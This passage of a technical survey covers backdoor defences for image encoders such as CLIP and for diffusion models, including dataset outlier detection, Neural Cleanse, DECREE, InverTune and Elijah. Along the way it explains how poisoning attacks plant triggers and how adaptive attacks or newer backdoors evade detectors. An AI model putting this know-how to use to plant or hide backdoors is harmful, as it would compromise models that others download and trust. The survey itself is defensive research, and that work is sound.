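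The poisoned sample has the highest score by a wide margin. If we add two more poisoned samples, at 8.1 and 8.2, each of the three has two close neighbors, and their scores drop to 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, below the score of clean samples A and D. A defender could run into this problem by comparing every image with the whole dataset, but small random batches make it unlikely.

In practice, the method uses k = 16, so a few poisoned images in the same batch have little effect on detection. For a patch trigger, the AUROC stayed above 99.8% up to a poisoning rate of 5%. At 10% it fell to 63%, but increasing k to 256 raised it to 99.99%. Huang and colleagues consider such high poisoning rates unrealistic because of the cost to the attacker.

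### How well outlier detection works

Huang and colleagues poisoned CC3M in ten ways and trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The table shows six of the ten attacks. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: false alarms | ViT-B/16: AUROC | ViT-B/16: false alarms |
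|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 99.61% | 0.27% | 97.71% | 12.77% |
| Faint second picture blended in | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.72% |
| Three triggers with three targets | 98.74% | 4.36% | 86.16% | 56.07% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 97.10% | 11.23% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| Targeted poisoning of one image | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |

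Because many links had expired, the researchers obtained only 2.3 million pairs of CC3M, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned pairs. To catch 95% of them in the patch attack on ResNet-50, a defender would also delete about 5,750 clean pairs. Fewer than 4% of the deleted pairs would be poisoned, but losing 0.25% of a web dataset does almost no harm.

The method does worse against the attack with truthful captions, in which the patch appears only on pictures whose captions already name the target. A patched picture of bananas probably keeps many of its natural neighbours, so it stands out less. On two larger datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, the AUROC for this attack was between 89% and 90%, even with ResNet-50.

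The results for the vision transformer are weaker overall, although some of the attacks barely worked on it. For several triggers, the plain distance to the 16th neighbour did better than SLOF, with an AUROC of 99.68% on the blended picture, for instance. Huang and colleagues suggest searching for poisoned samples with a ResNet-50 whatever the final encoder will be, since the defender can train any encoder on the cleaned data.

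The search took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two detectors developed for labelled data. The 15 minutes don't include training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings, which took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four cards. After the search, the defender has to train again on the remaining data. CC3M is small by current standards, and at the same speed the search alone would take a little over three weeks for five billion pairs.

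To test whether deleting suspicious pairs removes the backdoor, the researchers discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a variant of SLOF and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The success rate was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the three triggers with three targets, but was below 1% for the other attacks they retested by retraining. Adding a training objective brought both of the higher rates below 1%. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two methods that train on the poisoned data with built-in safeguards, left the success rate of targeted poisoning at 100%.

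Removing a tenth of the training data barely reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. In the patch experiment, it fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. One reason is that CC3M contains many useless samples, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available, paired with the original captions. But a model with 17% accuracy is weak. The clean CLIP encoder in the Rickrolling experiments reached about 70% on a similar test, and it is unclear whether removing a tenth of the data would have so little effect on an encoder of that quality.

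Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker controls the training and penalises high outlier scores for the poisoned images. The detector still identified the poisoned images, with an AUROC of 100%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one trigger and one kind of penalty.

A more important gap for image generators is that Huang and colleagues tested their detector only on triggers in images, not in captions. The part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses is the text encoder, which Carlini and Terzis mention they also managed to attack by poisoning.

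### The birthday cake again

The evidence that the birthday cake pictures in CC3M accidentally created a backdoor is weaker than it looks. The pattern that Huang and colleagues reconstructed from their own model made the model treat 92.38% of test photographs as the target. As a control, they ran the same search twice with a great white shark as the target, and those patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of photographs. However, the shark searches started from random values, while the cake searches started from one of the cake pictures. The different starting points may explain part of the gap, and they make it less surprising that the result looked like a cake. Starting a shark search from a picture of a shark would be a fairer comparison.

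A defender can act on the finding without settling this question. The repeated pictures add little to the dataset, and a person can spot and delete them by looking through the images with the highest outlier scores.

### PatchSearch and ASSET

Two methods from 2023 look for poisoned samples in data without captions. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchSearch, which tests directly whether part of an image acts like a trigger. It trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts them into 1,000 clusters. In each image it scores, it finds the small region that most influences the choice of cluster, pastes that region onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many switch to the original image's cluster. Many switch if the region contains a trigger. To save time, PatchSearch scores only about 6% of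 the images, concentrating on the most suspicious clusters. It then uses the 20 highest-scoring patches to train a classifier that checks the whole dataset.

On about 127,000 images, of which 0.5% or 1% were poisoned, PatchSearch had 98–99% recall and 48–60% precision. It needs no images known to be clean, but it assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, so it would probably miss a trigger such as a photo filter. It also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. With one combination of network and training method, the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poisoned images, although it still worked on 14% of triggered images. Tejankar and colleagues got around this by searching with a different model that was easier to backdoor.

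*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the trigger, but it requires a small set of clean images. It trains a model to have both a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the whole training set. For clean training images, the two goals roughly cancel out. Poisoned images are affected mainly by the second goal, so they end up with a high loss and the defender can pick them out.

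This simple version fails when few samples are poisoned, because the second goal outweighs the first and clean images get a high loss too. ASSET therefore adds an inner round that selects the most suspicious samples and raises the loss only on those. ASSET also assumes that at most half of the data are poisoned. For comparison, Pan and colleagues adapted several older detectors to unlabelled images and found that none caught more than 26% of the poisoned samples on average.

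They left CLIP out of their study because it also trains on text, and PatchSearch doesn't use captions either. The PatchSearch experiments also used poisoning rates 50 to 100 times the 0.01% that can be enough to backdoor CLIP. Local outlier detection is therefore the best supported of the three methods for a dataset of image-caption pairs.

### Why matching images to captions is a weak test

A May 2026 test by Braun and colleagues suggests that using CLIP to discard pairs whose captions don't fit their images won't help much with the training data of an image generator. In each poisoned pair, they had edited a small symbol into an ordinary scene and put the trigger word into the caption. The CLIP similarity between the phrase "anarchy symbol" and the images was almost the same before and after the edit.

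The test compared images with the target, not with their own captions, and it provided examples rather than a detector's error rate. But if CLIP barely detects the symbol when the text names it, a caption that omits the symbol is unlikely to lower the similarity score much, because CLIP gives one score for the whole picture and most of the picture matches the caption.

Caption matching should work better against the banana attack, where the captions don't describe the scenes at all. But the poisoned pairs would still be hard to tell from the many clean web pairs with poor captions, such as the placeholder pictures in CC3M. The attacker can also patch only pictures of bananas, so that every caption is true. The defender would need a CLIP model trained on other data, because one trained on the poisoned pairs will have learned to associate the patch with the word "banana".

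A defender who knew the target could do much better. Braun and colleagues used a classifier based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to look for the target in generated images, and in their manual check it was right more than 99% of the time. But a defender cleaning a dataset usually doesn't know which symbol to look for.

### Models that arrive finished

Data cleaning protects only models that the defender trains afterwards. A clean dataset supplied with a downloaded encoder proves little, because the supplier could have trained on extra pairs or changed the weights later. The Rickrolling attack retrained CLIP's text encoder after OpenAI had released it, so searching CLIP's original training data would not have revealed the backdoor. EvilEdit changes the denoising network's weights directly, so there is no poisoned dataset to search.

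Fine-tuning a downloaded encoder on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a whole backdoored encoder on clean, labelled images, the model still classified about 14% of triggered images as the target class, compared with 34.5% when they trained only a final layer on top. Braun and colleagues conclude that when an attacker has controlled a model's training, defenders should screen the model itself or check the images it generates.

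## Testing an image encoder by reconstructing its trigger

A defender who has only the finished encoder can still examine its weights. The main method is trigger inversion, in which the defender searches for a small change to an image that has the effect a backdoor would have, and uses the size of that change to judge whether the encoder is backdoored. The search follows gradients through the network, so it requires white-box access. It also requires some clean images, but not the training data or the real trigger. Huang and colleagues used a search of this kind to recover the birthday cake pattern.

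### Neural Cleanse: one search for each class

Making a clean classifier label every picture "stop sign" normally requires covering a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for that label, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each class, it finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images from all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably an attacker's target.

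A patch consists of a pattern t, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Applying the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

The pattern replaces a pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. For each class y, the search minimises

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is small if the classifier f assigns the patched images to class y. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch kept working on more than 99% of images.

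The search finds some patch for every class, even in a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for what counts as unusually small. Neural Cleanse takes the median patch size and measures how far each class's patch size is from it. It then multiplies the median of these distances by 1.4826 to get the typical spread. A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by that spread, and a class whose patch is smaller than the median is suspicious if its index is above 2.

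Suppose five classes need patches of size 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median size is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10. The median distance is 10, so the spread is 14.8. The first class has an index of 80 / 14.8 = 5.4, and the second has an index of 0.7.

In tests on six backdoored classifiers, the index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean versions. The method also flagged classes that had no backdoor in two of the backdoored models, 23 of 1,283 in one and 1 of 2,622 in the other. A recovered trigger sets off the backdoor but may look nothing like the attacker's trigger. Four of the models had a plain white square as their trigger, and the recovered patch appeared in the same corner, sometimes with pixels missing. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, and the recovered patch appeared in a different place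 and was 6 to 11 times smaller than the original, although it activated the same backdoor neurons.

Testing takes longer as the number of classes grows. Testing a face recognition model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early.

### Why this fails on an encoder

An encoder outputs an embedding, so a scanner has no classes to go through. One workaround is to train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), using a backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of the digit 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, another scanner for classifiers.

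| Data used to train the classifier | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.18: found | 1.00: found |
| Animals and vehicles (STL-10) | 1.23: missed | 0.44: missed |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.49: missed | 0.36: missed |

Both scanners found the backdoor only when the target was among the classifier's classes. This is a little surprising, because the encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding. Even a traffic sign classifier should therefore put most of them into one class, and a small patch should be enough to move other images into that class. Apparently the effect wasn't distinct enough for the scanners to detect. Feng and colleagues report this comparison for a single encoder, so it doesn't show how often scanning would fail when the classifier lacks the target class.

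Still, a defender can't rely on guessing the right task, because an encoder can be used for a huge number of them. Training one of these classifiers for each guess also took between 15 minutes and an hour. And when CLIP is used for zero-shot classification, there is no trained classifier to scan.

Another option is to train a detector on many examples of clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues point out that one such method needs 2,048 models of each kind. Each backdoored encoder takes 48 hours to make, so the backdoored half alone would take about 11 years of computing.

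### DECREE: a patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, doesn't need classes or a guess about the target. It relies on the close clustering of triggered images that Carlini and Terzis had seen in CLIP. Feng and colleagues measured this clustering by averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random images.

| | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
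|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Pasting the same patch onto all the images makes their embeddings only slightly more similar in a clean encoder, but almost identical in the backdoored one.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It starts with a random mask and pattern and pastes them onto a batch of N clean images, using the same formula for x′ as Neural Cleanse. (The formula printed in the DECREE paper treats the mask as the part of the image that stays. Minimising that would enlarge the patch, so the mask has to mean the part replaced.) If E is the encoder, the loss is the average similarity over all pairs of patched images, with a minus sign:

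L = −(1/N²) Σ_p Σ_q cos(E(x′_p), E(x′_q))

DECREE then looks for the smallest patch that makes the images almost identical to the encoder:

minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to L < −0.99

A clean encoder tends to keep different images apart, so a patch that maps them all to the target has to be large enough to hide much of what distinguishes them. In a backdoored encoder, a small patch can be enough.

Image sizes differ between encoders, so DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest value that the same sum can take for an input image x̂:

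PL¹ = ‖m‖₁ / ‖x̂‖₁

It flags the encoder if this score is below 0.1. This fixed threshold replaces the anomaly index because the method runs only one search, rather than one for each class, and so has no other patches to compare with.

### A worked decision

Suppose a defender tests an encoder for 32 × 32-pixel colour images. Each pixel has three colour values, so the denominator is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. To keep the arithmetic short, let the batch contain only three images.

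At the end of the search, the three pairs of patched images have similarities of 0.991, 0.993 and 0.995. The formula counts each pair twice and also compares each image with itself, with a similarity of 1. The average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2.979) / 9 = 0.995, which is above the required 0.99. If the mask's size is 120, the score is 120 / 3,072 = 0.039, and DECREE flags the encoder.

On a second encoder, the search reaches the same similarity only with a mask of size 900, which gives a score of 0.293. This encoder passes because its mask is larger than the cutoff of about 307 for images of this size.

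Anyone who writes their own version should check whether it counts the mask once or three times per pixel. The published formula gives the mask one value per pixel, while an image has three color values per pixel, and counting the mask once instead of three times would shift every score relative to the threshold.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones.

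| Encoders | Backdoored ones found | Clean ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with an image as the target | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with captions as the target | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

The AUROC over all the encoders was 99.8%. In the three misses, the target was a set of captions containing the word "one". Feng and colleagues explain that such a target is less concentrated than a single image, because "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of a one" have slightly different embeddings. A somewhat higher threshold would have caught these encoders too.

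A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. The two classifier scanners took 3 to 10 minutes and also needed about an hour to train a classifier first. These times are for small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, so scanning a full-sized CLIP model would presumably take longer.

The test needs little data. It used 1,000 unlabelled images by default, and 50 gave almost the same score. The images didn't have to come from the encoder's training set, which is important for CLIP because OpenAI never released its training data. Encoders with trigger patches covering between 2% and 19% of the image all scored below 0.05. The trigger's colour affected the score more than its size did. Encoders with a green or purple trigger scored about 0.08, which is close to the threshold, while those with a white one scored 0.037.

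These results are excellent, but the conditions favoured the detector. All the triggers were patches, and when the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time. Two thirds of the backdoored encoders processed tiny images. All the CLIP encoders were ResNet-50s and seem to have started from the same downloaded model, so they provide little evidence about vision transformers. The detector raised no false alarms on 24 clean CLIP encoders, but with a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could still be above 10%.

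### What DECREE misses

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE on three newer attacks. It detected one, which used a patch and scored about 0.08, but missed the other two, which both scored about 0.23. One of these, CTRL, spreads its trigger over the whole image. The other, SSLBackdoor, used a patch but succeeded less than 10% of the time, so missing it is less serious.

They also tested two whole-image triggers from research on classifiers. In an encoder, these succeeded only 10% of the time, which is the chance rate for ten classes. That finding hasn't held up for CLIP. One of the two triggers, WaNet, warps the image slightly. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a WaNet backdoor in CLIP that worked 96% of the time, so defenders can't dismiss whole-image triggers as impractical.

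DECREE can't look for text triggers because its search changes colours by tiny amounts, and words can't be changed that way. It therefore tests only CLIP's image encoder, and the text encoder needs a different kind of search.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the backdoor to avoid it. Feng and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that penalised similarity among triggered images during training. The encoder's score rose to 0.14, enough to pass, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. With a weaker penalty, the success rate was 93.6%, and DECREE still detected the backdoor, with a score of 0.084. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly achieve both a high success rate and a passing score. That is probably right for this kind of penalty, but a backdoor that works seven times out of ten is still dangerous, especially if the attacker can retry without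 limit.

### How DECREE has fared since

Other researchers have since run DECREE on newer backdoors, mostly to show that their own attacks evade it. These tests can reveal a weakness in DECREE, but they don't measure how often a defender would encounter it.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (2025) tests DECREE on two image encoders, CLIP and EVA. DECREE detected an older attack, BadEncoder, in both, with scores below 0.1. It did not detect the new attack, BadVision, which scored 0.220 in CLIP and 0.498 in EVA, close to the clean encoders' scores.

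In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the triggers were ordinary concepts such as a clock, a mirror or a cushion. DECREE found none of the ten backdoored models. SSL-Cleanse, another detector for encoders trained without labels, found one. DECREE probably failed because it searches for a single fixed pattern, while a concept can take many visual forms.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a study of removing backdoors from CLIP, reports the most favourable result. The triggers DECREE recovered from the backdoored models were about ten times smaller than those from the clean model. The backdoors included WaNet and two others with whole-image triggers: Blended, which mixes in a faint second picture, and SIG, which adds faint stripes.

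This seems to contradict the failure on CTRL. One possible explanation is that some whole-image backdoors also react to a small patch, even though nobody trained them to. This would fit the results in Neural Cleanse, where some recovered patches looked nothing like the original trigger. If this explanation is right, whether DECREE finds a whole-image backdoor depends on the attack, and a defender can't know in advance which kind he is facing.

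The experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* also compare the suspect encoder's score with that of a clean encoder of the same architecture, which is better than relying on 0.1 alone. Clean copies of common architectures are easy to get from their original publishers, and a second scan takes very little time.

A backdoor can also stay dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the encoder. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against such an attack in *Poison-then-Hide*. Six of them, including DECREE and Neural Cleanse, didn't deal with it reliably because they reduced accuracy too much or failed after ordinary fine-tuning. The attack is limited by the attacker's need to foresee roughly what the buyer will use the encoder for. But an encoder that passes a scan on arrival may behave differently after fine-tuning, so the buyer should at least scan it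 again then.

A score far below a clean encoder's is good evidence of a backdoor, but a normal score mainly rules out a strong backdoor with a fixed patch.

### UNICORN and triggers that aren't patches

Neural Cleanse and DECREE both assume that the trigger replaces pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, dropped this assumption. They convert the image into another representation with a function φ, apply the mask and pattern there, and convert the result back:

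x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

A photo filter or a slight warping affects every pixel, but in a suitable representation it may be a small, fixed change. Nobody knows the right representation beforehand, so UNICORN trains one neural network to convert images into a representation (φ) and another to convert them back, while it searches for the mask and pattern. It also requires that the patched image resemble the original and that the trigger determine the classifier's output whatever else is in the picture. Without the second requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from about 94% to 65% in one set of tests.

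On a small classifier, the triggers UNICORN recovered for three photo filters worked 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 64% to 74% for those from Neural Cleanse. For WaNet, the figures were almost 100% and 62%. For patches, they were much closer, at 99.6% and 92.4%.

There is less evidence that UNICORN can help someone vet an encoder. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on one encoder attack, BadEncoder, with three targets and an ordinary white patch as the trigger. The recovered triggers worked 97% of the time, but the search used a reference picture of each target class. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to try many pictures. The experiment shows that UNICORN can reconstruct a trigger when the target class is known, but it doesn't test whether UNICORN can find an unknown backdoor.

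### InverTune: guessing the target first

DECREE flags backdoored encoders but doesn't identify the target or repair the encoder. InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, tries to do both for CLIP in three stages. It assumes a backdoor in the image encoder and needs neither the poisoned data nor prior knowledge of the target.

The first stage looks for the target with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern designed to make CLIP misclassify as many images as possible. The pattern isn't aimed at any particular class. In a backdoored model, however, the easiest way to cause errors tends to lead to the attacker's target. The defender classifies a large set of images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories with and without the pattern, and picks the category whose share of the answers grows most:

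target = the class y with the largest P_adv(y) − P_clean(y)

Sun and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor, all with "mushroom" as the target, and ran this test on 50,000 images. BadNet, BadEncoder and BadCLIP use patches, and the other three change the whole image.

| Attack | Increase for "mushroom" (percentage points) | Next largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | Agaric, 2.1 |
| Blended | 61.1 | Doormat, 4.8 |
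| BadNet | 39.9 | Echidna, 23.3 |
| SIG | 37.4 | Agaric, 17.6 |
| WaNet | 26.4 | Agaric, 26.0 |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | Pillow, 0.6 |

The method picked the right category all six times, but the strength of the signal varied widely. With BadCLIP, the number of images classified as mushrooms rose from 6 to 48,623. With BadEncoder, it rose only from 422 to 2,522, and a defender who saw that result alone might not consider it significant. The near tie for WaNet is not very worrying, because an agaric is a kind of mushroom and the next stage would probably work with either word.

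Some class ranks first even in a clean model, so the ranking alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Sun and colleagues give these counts only for backdoored models. A defender would need the same counts from a clean CLIP to know whether an increase of four points indicates a backdoor.

The target may also be missing from the list of 1,000 categories. Sun and colleagues argue that the list is broad enough to contain something similar. The closeness of "agaric" and "mushroom" gives this some support, but all the targets they tried were on the list. A company logo or a particular person's face would be a harder test.

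### Recovering the trigger and repairing CLIP

Once InverTune has a likely target, it searches for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with a loss made for CLIP:

5 · L_align + 0.5 · L_emb + L_sim + 0.01 · ‖m‖₁

L_align is small if CLIP matches the patched image to the target's description better than to those of the other classes. L_emb is the distance between the embeddings of the patched and original images, which keeps the search from moving the embedding further than necessary. L_sim is small if the two images look alike, and the last term keeps the mask small. The recovered triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, always a little less often than the real ones. They appeared in the correct corner for the three patch attacks and were spread over several regions for the whole-image attacks.

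The third stage uses the recovered trigger to find and retrain the neurons that carry the backdoor. For each layer, InverTune compares the average activation μ on clean images with that on triggered ones:

difference = ‖μ_clean − μ_triggered‖ / ‖μ_clean‖

InverTune selects the layers whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean. A ResNet-50 has four large blocks of layers, with differences of 0.14, 0.18, 0.14 and 1.38. The cut-off is 0.99, so only the last block qualifies. A clustering algorithm then divides that block's neurons into two groups by how strongly they react to the trigger, and InverTune retrains only the group that reacts more. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the effect is much less concentrated. Three middle blocks exceed the cut-off of 0.292, one of them only slightly, at 0.300.

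The retraining aims to make the selected neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one, and to preserve the similarities between clean images and their descriptions. Without the second goal, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.12%. The whole procedure used 50,000 clean images, but this last stage needed only 64.

| Attack | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
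|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 0.49% | 58.3% → 55.3% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 0.14% | 58.7% → 53.5% |
| BadNet | 87.73% | 0.02% | 58.2% → 56.1% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 0.28% | 58.3% → 54.3% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 0.09% | 58.6% → 54.8% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 1.02% | 53.1% → 55.8% |

A second table in the paper gives even lower success rates after repair for SIG (0.03%) and BadEncoder (0.02%), but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

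BadCLIP still succeeded 86% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on ten times as much clean data. Recovering the trigger was also essential. When Sun and colleagues skipped the second stage and retrained with the adversarial pattern from the first, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. The adversarial pattern can be used to identify the target, but it evidently doesn't activate the backdoor as the trigger does.

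The repair reduces accuracy more on vision transformers. For BadCLIP, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 59.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 61.0% to 54.8% on ViT-B/32, although the attack success rate dropped below 0.2% on both. An operator may find a loss of six or seven points unacceptable and prefer to download a fresh copy of CLIP from a trusted source. Repair makes more sense for an encoder with valuable fine-tuning that is hard to repeat.

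Sun and colleagues tested only CLIP models and report no adaptive attack. InverTune's later stages depend on the first, so an attacker might try to make the adversarial pattern point to the wrong class. InverTune would then reconstruct a trigger for that class and retrain the wrong neurons. A defender can at least look for warning signs, such as a top class with only a narrow lead or a recovered trigger that covers much of the image.

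*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a newer method that also reconstructs triggers and uses them for repair. It is designed for prompt-tuned CLIP, where the user trains only the prompts and leaves the encoders unchanged, and it searches for triggers using images unrelated to the user's task. With the same settings, it also separated three poisoned image encoders from clean ones and identified the correct target. The triggers were faint overlays of noise, a triangle and written text, all whole-image triggers of the kind that Feng and colleagues had left outside DECREE's scope. Three encoders are too few to estimate an error rate. Jin and colleagues found that CLIP-Inspector was the only one of the seven defences they tested that could detect and repair the dormant backdoor, though only in CLIP models.

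In the repair experiments in *CLIP-Inspector*, retraining prompt-tuned models with the recovered trigger reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%, with no loss of accuracy. Retraining on clean images alone, as a control, reduced it only to 64.6%.

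## Reconstructing triggers hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, and some attacks hide the trigger in that noise. The backdoored model generates ordinary pictures unless the noise contains a particular pattern, which makes it generate the attacker's target. A defender with white-box access can use trigger inversion to search for this pattern, as with an image encoder, but without classes or embeddings as a guide.

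### How a pattern in the noise selects the picture

Each number in the starting noise normally comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding a trigger r shifts the mean of each number by the corresponding value in r, so the distribution of the whole noise changes from N(0, I) to N(r, I). The trigger can be a grey box in one corner or a picture such as a stop sign.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) introduced an attack of this kind, BadDiffusion. For poisoned samples, the attacker mixes the target image y with noise and a growing amount of the trigger:

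x_t = √a_t · y + √(1 − a_t) · ε + (1 − √a_t) · r

Without the last term, this is the standard formula for adding noise to an image. As a_t falls towards 0, the target fades and x_t approaches ε + r. The network learns to reverse this process, so it turns noise that contains the trigger into the target. The attacker has to change the training procedure as well as the data.

TrojDiff, from 2023, also makes the noise weaker when it adds the trigger. VillanDiffusion extends the attack to more types of diffusion model and to faster ways of generating images. One version puts triggers, such as "latte", in the prompt.

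### Who controls the noise

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, imagine that a start-up downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it and sells access to it, and that an attacker then makes the service produce an illegal image. They don't explain how the attacker gets the trigger pattern into the starting noise. This would be difficult with most text-to-image services, because the user sends only a prompt and perhaps a seed, a number from which the server computes the noise. Trying different seeds wouldn't help, because ordinary noise practically never contains a pattern as strong as the triggers in these experiments.

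To insert the trigger, the attacker would need a service that lets users supply the starting noise, or access to the code that generates it. Someone who can change that code could usually make the service return any image, without a backdoor in the model. TrojDiff requires more access, because the attacker must also switch the model to a separate denoising procedure.

The threat is more realistic for systems that start from an image the user supplies. BadDiffusion also works on inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of a picture. If the incomplete picture contains the trigger, the model returns the target. An and colleagues report detecting and removing a backdoor in an inpainting model.

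An operator whose service takes only prompts can rule out noise triggers by drawing the noise with trusted code and refusing noise from outside. Scanning the model makes more sense for an image-editing service or for someone who distributes the model.

### Elijah: looking for a shift that persists

For the backdoor to work, the effect of the trigger must persist through the denoising steps. At each step, triggered inputs differ from clean ones on average by some multiple of r, and the network's output has to preserve a shift in the same direction. Elijah searches for a pattern τ with this property. For a network M that predicts noise, it minimises

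‖ mean_ε M(ε + τ, T) − λ · τ ‖

where T is the step at which denoising starts and ε is fresh random noise. The network's predictions for clean noise average out to about zero, so the mean shows the shift that τ causes. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1 on some of their models. If τ raises a pixel by 2, the predicted noise at that pixel should therefore rise by 1 on average. They use only step T because the inputs for later steps would have to come from running the model. The search needs no images.

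The defender then generates 16 images from noise containing the recovered pattern and computes two features:

- The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images. It is low in a backdoored model, because the images all resemble the target.
- The total variation loss measures how noisy the images are. It tends to be high in a clean model, which has never learned to deal with shifted noise and produces poor pictures from it.

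If the defender has clean models and models with a different backdoor, they can train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to separate the two groups by these features. A defender with only clean models instead sets a threshold on one feature, chosen so that it wrongly flags 5% of those models.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The random forest was 98% to 100% accurate, depending on the attack and the type of model, and the thresholds were 92% to 100% accurate. Many of the models produced images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

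To remove a backdoor, Elijah retrains the model M_θ against a frozen copy M_f, with the loss

‖M_θ(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ + ‖M_θ(ε) − M_f(ε)‖ + ordinary training loss

The first term makes the model treat triggered noise like clean noise, and the second keeps its response to clean noise unchanged. With these two terms alone, the attacker's trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Adding the ordinary training loss solved this problem. This loss requires clean images, but the model can generate them itself, and the generated images worked about as well as a tenth of the real training data.

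On average, the repair cut the attack success rate by 99% and worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance by 3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the real data left the success rate near 100%. An and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, one that trained against Elijah's loss and one that introduced the shift a step later, but neither implanted a working backdoor.

### TERD: one formula for several attacks

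Elijah's λ is a guess about how the attacker trained the model. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoid the guess by writing all three attacks as

x_t = a(x_0, t) · x_0 + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

where x_0 is the target image. The defender knows a and b from the normal process. The function c depends on the attack, but it must rise from 0 to about 1 by step T. The attack also determines how much of the trigger appears in the network's output, and the defender doesn't know this amount either.

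TERD cancels the unknown amount by comparing two random noises, ε_1 and ε_2, with the same candidate trigger and the same step. Let F be the network's prediction, and let e_1 = F(x_t(ε_1, r), t) − ε_1 and e_2 = F(x_t(ε_2, r), t) − ε_2 be its errors. Both errors contain the same multiple of the trigger, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The search minimises

‖e_1 − e_2‖ − λ · ‖r‖

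The last term, whose λ is only a small weight, keeps the search from settling on r = 0.

To compute x_t, the defender also needs the target image, which is unknown. TERD therefore estimates the trigger in two stages. It first searches only near step T, where the target has almost faded, and substitutes random noise for the target to get a rough trigger. It then generates an image from the rough trigger in ten quick steps, takes that image as the target, and refines the trigger using steps near both ends of the process.

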